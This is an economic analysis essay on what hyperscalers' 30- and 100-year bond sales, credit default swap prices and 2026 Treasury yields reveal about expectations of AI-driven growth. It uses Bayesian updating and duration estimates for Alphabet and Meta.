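For Alphabet, Nvidia and Meta, each figure in the first column is the July price minus the increase listed in Business Today's *Nearly $500 billion in debt issued in 2026* (2026).

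A swap's price gives a rough probability of default. If lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar in a default, they lose 60 cents, so Oracle's premium of 2.88% covers the expected loss when the chance of default is 2.88 / 0.6 = 4.8% a year. Over five years, that comes to a little over 20%. The same calculation gives about 7% for Alphabet.

These are probably overestimates, because sellers also want to be paid for taking the risk. The Corner's *Tech giants' CDSs trigger warnings over AI debt* quotes analysts who make a similar point and notes that trading is thin enough for small orders to move prices. Many buyers also use the swaps for purposes other than protection against default. Mint's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* reports that when the price of Oracle's swaps tripled in 2025, traders were using them to hedge against a slump in AI shares, and few expected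 Oracle to default soon.

This doesn't mean that lenders expect slow growth. Suppose a company has a 75% chance of tripling in value and a 25% chance of failing. On average, its shareholders more than double their money. Its lenders get the same interest whether the company triples in value or merely survives, and they lose money if it fails. A company's share price and the cost of insuring its debt can therefore rise together. A lender could even expect explosive growth but worry that a rival of the borrower will capture the profits.

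Credit spreads also leave out the part of interest rates that the AI growth argument is about. If expected growth raised Treasury yields and Meta's yields by three percentage points each, Meta's spread wouldn't change.

Andrews and Farboodi found that corporate spreads widened around the 13 AI releases that pushed back the forecast arrival of general AI, and showed no significant change around the other 17. This suggests that lenders fear AI will disappoint. They may also have too many of these bonds to absorb. Business Standard reports that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt fell by the most in nearly nine months after the company limited its future fundraising to $20 billion.

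### Why long yields rose in 2026

The ten-year Treasury yield rose from 3.96% in late February 2026 to 5.31% on 5 October, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), another German market report. There are more ordinary explanations for this rise than the market coming to expect transformative AI.

Inflation is the most obvious explanation for the rise in Treasury yields. The Iran war raised energy prices, and the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate in September. Asianet Newsable's *US 10-Year Treasury Yield Soars To 24-Year High* quotes a Morningstar strategist who says that inflation concerns drove most of the year's rise in yields. It also cites an estimate that investors went from expecting at least one percentage point of rate cuts by June 2027 to expecting 1.25 points of increases. If investors expected that 2.25-point difference to last two years, it would add only about 0.45 points to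 the ten-year yield, less than half of the rise since January. The rest must come from an expectation that rates will stay higher for longer, or from a larger term premium.

This explanation can hold even though, as BNN Bloomberg observed, real yields rose while inflation expectations did not. A central bank fights inflation by raising real short-term rates. If investors expect it to succeed, TIPS yields rise and breakeven inflation barely moves, with no change in anyone's view of growth.

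Government borrowing could also help explain high real yields. Fortune (2026) puts federal debt at $40 trillion, the yearly deficit at nearly $2 trillion and interest costs at $1 trillion. Yields might include a risk premium for political uncertainty too, as Zawya suggested after President Trump pressed the Fed to cut rates. Rachel (2025) estimates that the neutral rate would be only 0 to 1.2% if existing trends continued. He lists AI, deglobalization and a shrinking premium on safe assets among the forces that could raise it.

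AI borrowing itself may have pushed yields up. Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* quotes an investor who compares the hyperscalers' capital spending to a federal stimulus package. A later article, also called *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), cites an estimate by the rating agency Fitch that investment-grade companies outside finance sold about $940 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026, 33% more than a year earlier. The increase of about $230 billion is only around an eighth of the federal deficit, but it was new borrowing, while the deficit was already large in 2025.

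Corporate bonds push up Treasury yields most when investors treat the two as close substitutes. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that hyperscalers' bonds have become less like Treasuries as their spreads have widened. A fund manager told Axios that large institutions can also take only limited credit risk, and that the corporate bond market is too small for them to replace all their Treasuries. AI borrowing is therefore probably a smaller cause of higher Treasury yields than inflation.

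### The cost of betting on higher rates

Investors who do expect explosive growth may have little influence on bond prices, because betting against bonds is expensive and risky. Suppose an investor borrows a 30-year Treasury, sells it for $100 and plans to buy it back later for less. While she waits, she owes the bond's lender the coupon of $5.40 a year and earns about 4.34% by keeping the cash in three-month Treasury bills, so waiting costs her about $1.06 a year. If yields jump to 10% after five years, she gains about $42, minus the roughly $6 that waiting cost her.

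Those are good odds for a believer if she can hold the position for five years. If a recession cuts yields by one point in the first year, the bond will rise to about $116 and she will have to post another $16 of collateral for each $100 she has bet. A fund's clients might well withdraw their money at that point, even if the fund's forecast about AI is right. A fund manager's commentary from Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that investors can still expect yields to fall in recessions, despite doubts about government finances.

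The government can also move prices against an investor who bets on higher yields. Richter reports that when the ten-year yield reached 5% in October 2023, buyers drove it down to 4.83% within hours, and the Treasury later scaled back its plans to sell long-term debt. In 2026 the Treasury bought back bonds to ease the pressure on the market. In *America's Risky Debt*, Lustig (2026) wants the Fed to commit to staying out of the bond market except in narrowly defined circumstances, because its interventions hide what investors think of the government's finances. Interventions also make it harder to profit from a correct forecast of higher yields, since officials are most likely to step in when yields are rising sharply.

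Investors who believe in transformative AI have more attractive bets than shorting Treasuries. Shares in a successful AI company could rise many times over, while a bet against a bond can earn at most the bond's price. Treasury yields may therefore reflect the expectations of pension funds, banks and foreign governments more than those of the most committed believers.

A company that sells a 40-year bond can make much the same bet on better terms. It pays a credit spread, but it puts up no collateral, and nobody can force it to buy the bond back if yields fall. It also gets cash to spend on data centers. A hyperscaler that expected much higher interest rates would be in a better position to act on that belief than almost any investor.

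## How much the maturity choices reveal about expected growth

A company that expects explosive growth has good reason to sell 30-year bonds, but so does a company that only wants to avoid refinancing in a slump. A bond sale should therefore change an outsider's mind only to the extent that believers in transformative AI are more likely than other companies to make one.

### Updating on a bond sale

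Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's managers expect transformative AI soon. Suppose also that the company has a 90% chance of selling 30-year bonds if its managers expect this, and a 75% chance if they don't (all three numbers are illustrative). Out of 100 such companies, 20 have managers who expect transformative AI soon, and 18 of those sell the bonds. Of the other 80 companies, 60 sell them. Managers expect transformative AI soon at 18 of the 78 companies that sell, so after seeing a company sell the bonds, the outsider should raise the estimate from 20% to about 23%.

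Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step. The odds of belief start at 1 to 4, and the sale multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, which is called the likelihood ratio. How large the ratio is depends mostly on what non-believers do:

| Chance that a non-believer sells 30-year bonds | Likelihood ratio | Chance of belief after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 31% |
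| 0.75 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 20% |

The best guide to the first column is how a company borrowed before it had any special reason to think about AI. Microsoft sold 40-year notes in 2017 and Alphabet did in 2020, so a chance of 0.75 or higher seems about right. If a company had never borrowed for more than ten years and then sold 30-year bonds, 0.1 might be reasonable, and the sale would be strong evidence.

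Each new bond sale by the same company adds less evidence than it would if the sales were independent. Ten independent sales with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise the chance of belief from 20% to 61%. But if a company sells 30-year bonds out of habit, it will do so all ten times, and an outsider who has seen the first sale learns little from the other nine.

Alphabet's 100-year bond was unusual, but an unusual choice is good evidence only if believers in AI-driven growth are much more likely to make it than non-believers. When interest rates jump, a company gains hardly more from having sold a 100-year bond than a 30-year one, so a believer has little extra reason to sell one. If 3% of believers and 2% of non-believers would sell a 100-year bond, a sale would raise the probability that the seller is a believer from, say, 20% to only 27%.

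The hyperscalers borrow for longer than most companies. TwentyFour Asset Management calculates that 41% of the bonds they sold in 2025 and 2026 had maturities beyond 15 years, compared with 16% for an index of US corporate bonds. This comparison exaggerates the difference if the index classifies bonds by their remaining life, since a 30-year bond sold in 2008 now has less than 15 years left. Many companies in the index also have weaker credit ratings and would struggle to borrow for so long. And 41% is less than the long-term share of Meta's August 2024 bond sale, in which it borrowed 57% of the money for 30 years or more.

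Changes in a company's own borrowing over time are better evidence than comparisons with other companies, because the company's lasting habits don't affect them. Alphabet's maturities got shorter as its borrowing grew. The dollar bonds it sold in May 2025 had an average maturity of about 24 years, and those it sold that November about 20, according to its annual report. The average was 15 years for the dollar bonds it sold in February 2026, according to a later quarterly report (Alphabet, 2026). Across all currencies, the average fell from about 18 years in 2025 to 16 in the first half of 2026, or to 14 without the 100-year bond.

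### Turning a break-even probability into growth

In the earlier example, a 30-year bond was worth its extra cost if the company saw at least a 13.4% chance of long-term rates jumping to 10% after five years. The Ramsey rule translates that probability into expected growth:

1. The jump from 5.5% to 10% is a rise of 4.5 percentage points.
2. A 13.4% chance of it adds 0.134 × 4.5 = 0.6 points to the average forecast for interest rates.
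3. The rule says that real rates rise by θ points for each extra point of growth. With θ = 1, the company's average growth forecast must therefore be about 0.6 points higher than it would be without the possible jump, for instance 2.6% a year instead of 2%.

The answer is 0.3 points with θ = 2 and 1.1 points with the average slope of 0.53 that Chow and colleagues estimated. All these figures assume that inflation and the company's credit spread stay the same and that the faster growth lasts for the rest of the bond's life.

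The same calculation gives about 0.9 points for Meta's 30-year notes of October 2025, for which the required chance of rates jumping to 10% was 20%. For the more expensive notes of November 2026, it gives about 1.2 points if rates might jump by the same amount, from 7.5% to about 11.9%, and about 1.0 points if they might jump only to 10%.

The threshold also depends on whether the company expects a small chance of a large rise in rates or a smaller, certain rise. If rates were sure to go from 5.5% to 6.1%, the company would gain $7.60 per $100 on the old bond, more than the $5.47 needed to break even. A guaranteed rise of just over 0.4 points would be enough. A bond's price falls by less with each further point that rates rise, so a small chance of a large rise is worth less to the borrower than a guaranteed smaller rise with the same average.

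Each of these numbers is the lowest growth forecast that would justify the long bond if the company sold it only to bet on interest rates. It isn't an estimate of what the company believes, because a company with a much higher forecast would sell the same bond. The sale therefore doesn't show whether a company expects 2.6% growth or 30%. Growth of 2.6% might reflect only a moderate productivity boom, far short of transformative AI.

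The minimum falls quickly if the company has another reason to borrow long. In the earlier slump example, a company without long-term debt lost $30 on each $100 it couldn't refinance. If the chance of that slump is 10%, long-term debt saves the company an average of $3 per $100, more than half of the $5.47. To justify borrowing long, it then needs to expect only a 6% chance of a jump in interest rates, or about 0.3 points of extra growth with θ = 1. If it puts the chance of the slump at 18%, borrowing long makes sense even if it expects no extra growth.

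A company can also expect higher rates simply because AI companies are borrowing so much. Hyperscalers know their own spending plans well before investors do, so a treasurer at one could easily have guessed that rivals had similar plans and decided to borrow before they did.

### What a jump in rates would be worth to Alphabet

The gain from a correct bet on interest rates is small compared with the value of these companies. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion has sold $50 billion of 30-year bonds, and rates jump to 10% after five years. The company gains 41% of that $50 billion, or about $20 billion, which is 0.7% of its value.

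The result is similar for Alphabet. At the end of June 2026, its long-term debt had a face value of $101 billion. The company was worth about $4.4 trillion, based on the average price of about $353 at which it sold shares that month and a count of about 12.3 billion shares, which is implied by the third-quarter earnings given in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Even if all of that debt had been 30-year bonds at 5.5%, the jump would have been worth $41 billion, or just under 1% of the company. By comparison, the share price fell by about 11% in one evening after the third-quarter results.

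However, Alphabet also lends money by holding bonds, which lose value when rates rise. We need to subtract those losses to find the effect of higher rates on the whole company. The table estimates how much Alphabet would have gained or lost from a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates at the end of 2025. The amounts are from the annual report, and the durations are rough estimates based on maturities and coupons.

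| Item | Amount | Estimated duration (years) | Gain or loss from a one-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's own notes, at market value | $45.6bn | 11 | +$5.0bn |
| Leases already running | $18.5bn | 3.7 | +$0.7bn |
| Cash and cash equivalents | $30.7bn | 0 | 0 |
| Securities due within a year | $26.7bn | 0.5 | −$0.1bn |
| Securities due in 1–5 years | $37.0bn | 2.5 | −$0.9bn |
| Securities due in 5–10 years | $12.8bn | 6 | −$0.8bn |
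| Securities due after 10 years | $13.3bn | 8 | −$1.1bn |
| Total | | | +$2.8bn |

The bonds Alphabet owns thus cancel more than half of the gain on the notes it has sold. The true net gain may be somewhat higher. Alphabet estimates that its investments would lose $162 million on the kind of bad day for interest rates that it expects about one day in 20. If we guess that rates rise by 0.1 percentage points on such a day, a full-point rise would cost about $1.6 billion rather than the $2.9 billion in the table, and the net gain would be about $4.1 billion.

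A year earlier, Alphabet would probably have lost slightly from higher rates, because it held $67 billion of debt securities and the market value of its own notes was only $9 billion. It therefore moved during 2025 towards the position that a believer in explosive growth would want. But any company that borrows nearly $40 billion at fixed rates in a year will move that way, whatever it believes.

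By June 2026, the market value of the notes had reached $94.9 billion. If interest rates rose equally in all of Alphabet's currencies, the same method gives a gain of about $7.6 billion for each percentage point. A 4.5-point rise would gain Alphabet at most about $34 billion, or 0.8% of the company's value.

Leases make the estimate less certain. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had signed leases, mostly for data centers, that hadn't started yet and would cost $58.5 billion over their lives. Some run as long as 25 years. If the rents are fixed and the average payment is ten years away (another guess), a one-point rise in rates would reduce the present value of those payments by about $3.6 billion. That is more than the total in the table, and a list of Alphabet's bonds would include none of it. By June, the total for leases that hadn't started had grown to $85.2 billion. The other hyperscalers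 have made similar commitments. According to Axios, the newspaper Nikkei puts the group's off-balance-sheet obligations, many of them leases, at as much as $1.65 trillion.

Interest-rate swaps could also change a company's exposure to interest rates, but Alphabet's accounts give little detail about them. Most of its derivatives at the end of 2025 were for foreign currencies. Interest-rate contracts had almost no effect on the year's results, and the accounts list no swap that turns the notes' fixed payments into floating ones. However, a $15.9 billion category of "other contracts" could include interest-rate swaps in either direction. Microsoft has used swaps on some of its fixed-rate debt. It classes them as fair-value hedges, which normally turn fixed payments into floating ones, whereas a company that expected rates to jump would want fixed payments.

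Alphabet's debt is much smaller than its other bets on AI. It gained $99 billion on its shareholdings in the second quarter of 2026, mainly on SpaceX, which owns xAI, and on one private company. It has also promised to cover up to $43.8 billion of other companies' data center payments if they default, and its purchase commitments grew from $149 billion to $811 billion in six months. These commitments don't fit well with the theory that insiders were raising money because they expected the boom to end badly. They are also better evidence of what Alphabet expects from AI than its bonds are. But most of the purchases are for computing equipment, and the supply contracts mostly run only to 2030. A company could expect enormous demand for computing until then without expecting the economy to grow much faster.

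The 2023 paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* predicted that AGI would raise interest rates and the prices of assets tied to AGI. If that is right, Alphabet's managers have far more to gain from the success of its AI than from the maturity of its debt.

### Whose belief the bonds reflect

A large company may not have a single opinion about AI, as we have assumed so far. The chief executive and the board decide how much to invest, while the finance chief and the treasurer usually work out the details of the borrowing. The treasurer has to keep cash available, protect the credit rating and avoid embarrassingly high interest costs. Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive is not normally part of the job.

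A chief executive could tell the treasurer to borrow for longer, but has little reason to when a correct bet would add less than 1% to the company's value. TwentyFour Asset Management says hyperscalers are not "price sensitive" because they have earned an average of 17.75% on their invested capital over 20 years, which makes borrowing at 5.5% to 7% easily worthwhile. If a company cares so little about whether it pays 5.5% or 7%, its choice between 10-year and 30-year debt is unlikely to rest on a careful forecast of interest rates.

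Bayes' rule can account for this distance between the chief executive and the treasurer. Suppose the chief executive's belief has only a one in four chance of affecting the choice of maturity. A believer's company then has a 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.79 chance of selling 30-year bonds, against 0.75 for any other company. A sale now raises the chance that the chief executive is a believer from 20% to only 21%.

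If leaders' beliefs affected maturities, the companies whose leaders expect AI to advance fastest should borrow for the longest terms. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any human within about two years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an October 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Neither company had sold 30-year bonds by the end of 2025, but their weak credit is enough to explain that, so their borrowing is little evidence for or against an effect of beliefs.

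Meta and Microsoft are a better comparison, because both could borrow for as long as they liked. In October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors he wanted to be ready for superintelligence within a few years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more skeptical. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing by 10% a year. In their next bond sales, Meta borrowed 37% of the money for 30 years or more, and Microsoft borrowed 24% for that long.

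That ranking fits the theory, but the history of Meta's borrowing doesn't. Meta's long-term share was 50% in 2023 and 57% in 2024, then fell after Zuckerberg made superintelligence a public goal. A lasting difference between the two finance departments would explain the ranking just as well. Public remarks also reflect private belief imperfectly, since all of these leaders have investors and staff to impress.

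### Choices that would be better evidence

A choice would be more informative if believers in AI-driven growth often made it and other companies rarely did. Borrowing far more long-term money than needed is a good example, because the extra debt costs interest every year and brings little benefit to a company with ordinary expectations.

Meta borrowed before it needed the money. Its free cash flow in 2025 was $43.6 billion, according to its full-year results, more than enough to pay for $31.6 billion of share repurchases and dividends. Its cash and securities rose from $44.4 billion at the end of September to $81.6 billion at the end of December. That increase was larger than the $30 billion it raised from bonds in October, so it spent little or none of the bond money that year.

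This is some evidence for a bet on interest rates, but Meta didn't borrow very far ahead. By June 2026 it had $90.3 billion of cash and securities and was spending $31.1 billion a quarter on capital projects, according to Meta (2026). That was enough for about nine months of spending. A cautious company with a large building program might well keep that much in reserve, but one that expected rates to jump within five years would want to borrow several years' funding in advance.

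Alphabet is similar. Asianet Newsable reports that it raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from shares in the third quarter of 2026, when its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion. That was far more than it needed to cover the quarter's shortfall, but in June it had already committed to pay $200.7 billion within a year for purchases and other contracts, and analysts expected its free cash flow to stay negative until the autumn of 2027.

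A company that expected higher rates would also keep borrowed money it hadn't yet spent in bank deposits and short-term securities, which it could soon reinvest at the new rates. Alphabet doesn't follow this strategy closely. In June 2026 it held $31.9 billion of securities due in more than five years, which would lose value if rates jumped. Just under half of its cash and debt securities were due within a year, about the same share as six months earlier. Some of the longer securities are probably mortgage-backed bonds, which are less sensitive to interest rates than their due dates suggest because homeowners often repay their mortgages early. Even so, selling the longer securities would have been an easy way to bet on higher rates without the bank fees of issuing new bonds.

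Swaps into fixed rates are the most direct way to bet on rising interest rates. At the quarterly pace that BNN Bloomberg reported, technology borrowers' swaps would be equivalent to $200 billion of ten-year bonds over a year, which is large compared with the $540 billion of ten-year notes that the US Treasury sold in a year. However, many of these borrowers had floating-rate loans, and a company that fixes the rate on a ten-year loan for ten years is only removing a risk. Swaps would be evidence of a bet if they ran for much longer than the loans or covered more than the company had borrowed at floating rates.

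When long-term borrowing costs hardly more than short-term borrowing, almost any company might sell long bonds. An investor at North Carolina's pension system told Fortune in March 2026 that hyperscalers' longer bonds offered "not much of a yield pickup at all". 24/7 Wall St. reported that the gap between two-year and ten-year Treasury yields fell from 0.74 percentage points in February to 0.29 in June. Sales of long bonds in those months were therefore weak evidence of what the companies believed about AI.

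Lenders became less eager during the year. Nearly all the bonds Meta sold in April 2026 carried wider credit spreads than its October bonds, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that investors ordered nearly five times as many hyperscaler bonds as were on sale in February, but less than twice as many by July. TwentyFour Asset Management observed that the companies had accepted higher borrowing costs and "changed nothing". This would reveal more about the growth they expect if they had kept selling as many long bonds when the extra cost of a long maturity rose, and not just the general cost of borrowing.

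By November, Meta had to pay 1.65 percentage points more to borrow for 30 years than for five. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that at that price a believer would still borrow a large share of the money long-term with probability 0.7, and a non-believer with probability 0.3. Borrowing a large share long-term would then have raised the probability that Meta was a believer from 20% to 37%. Instead, Meta borrowed only 18% of the dollar total for 30 years, which lowers the probability to about 10%, unless it was also fixing long-term rates with swaps.
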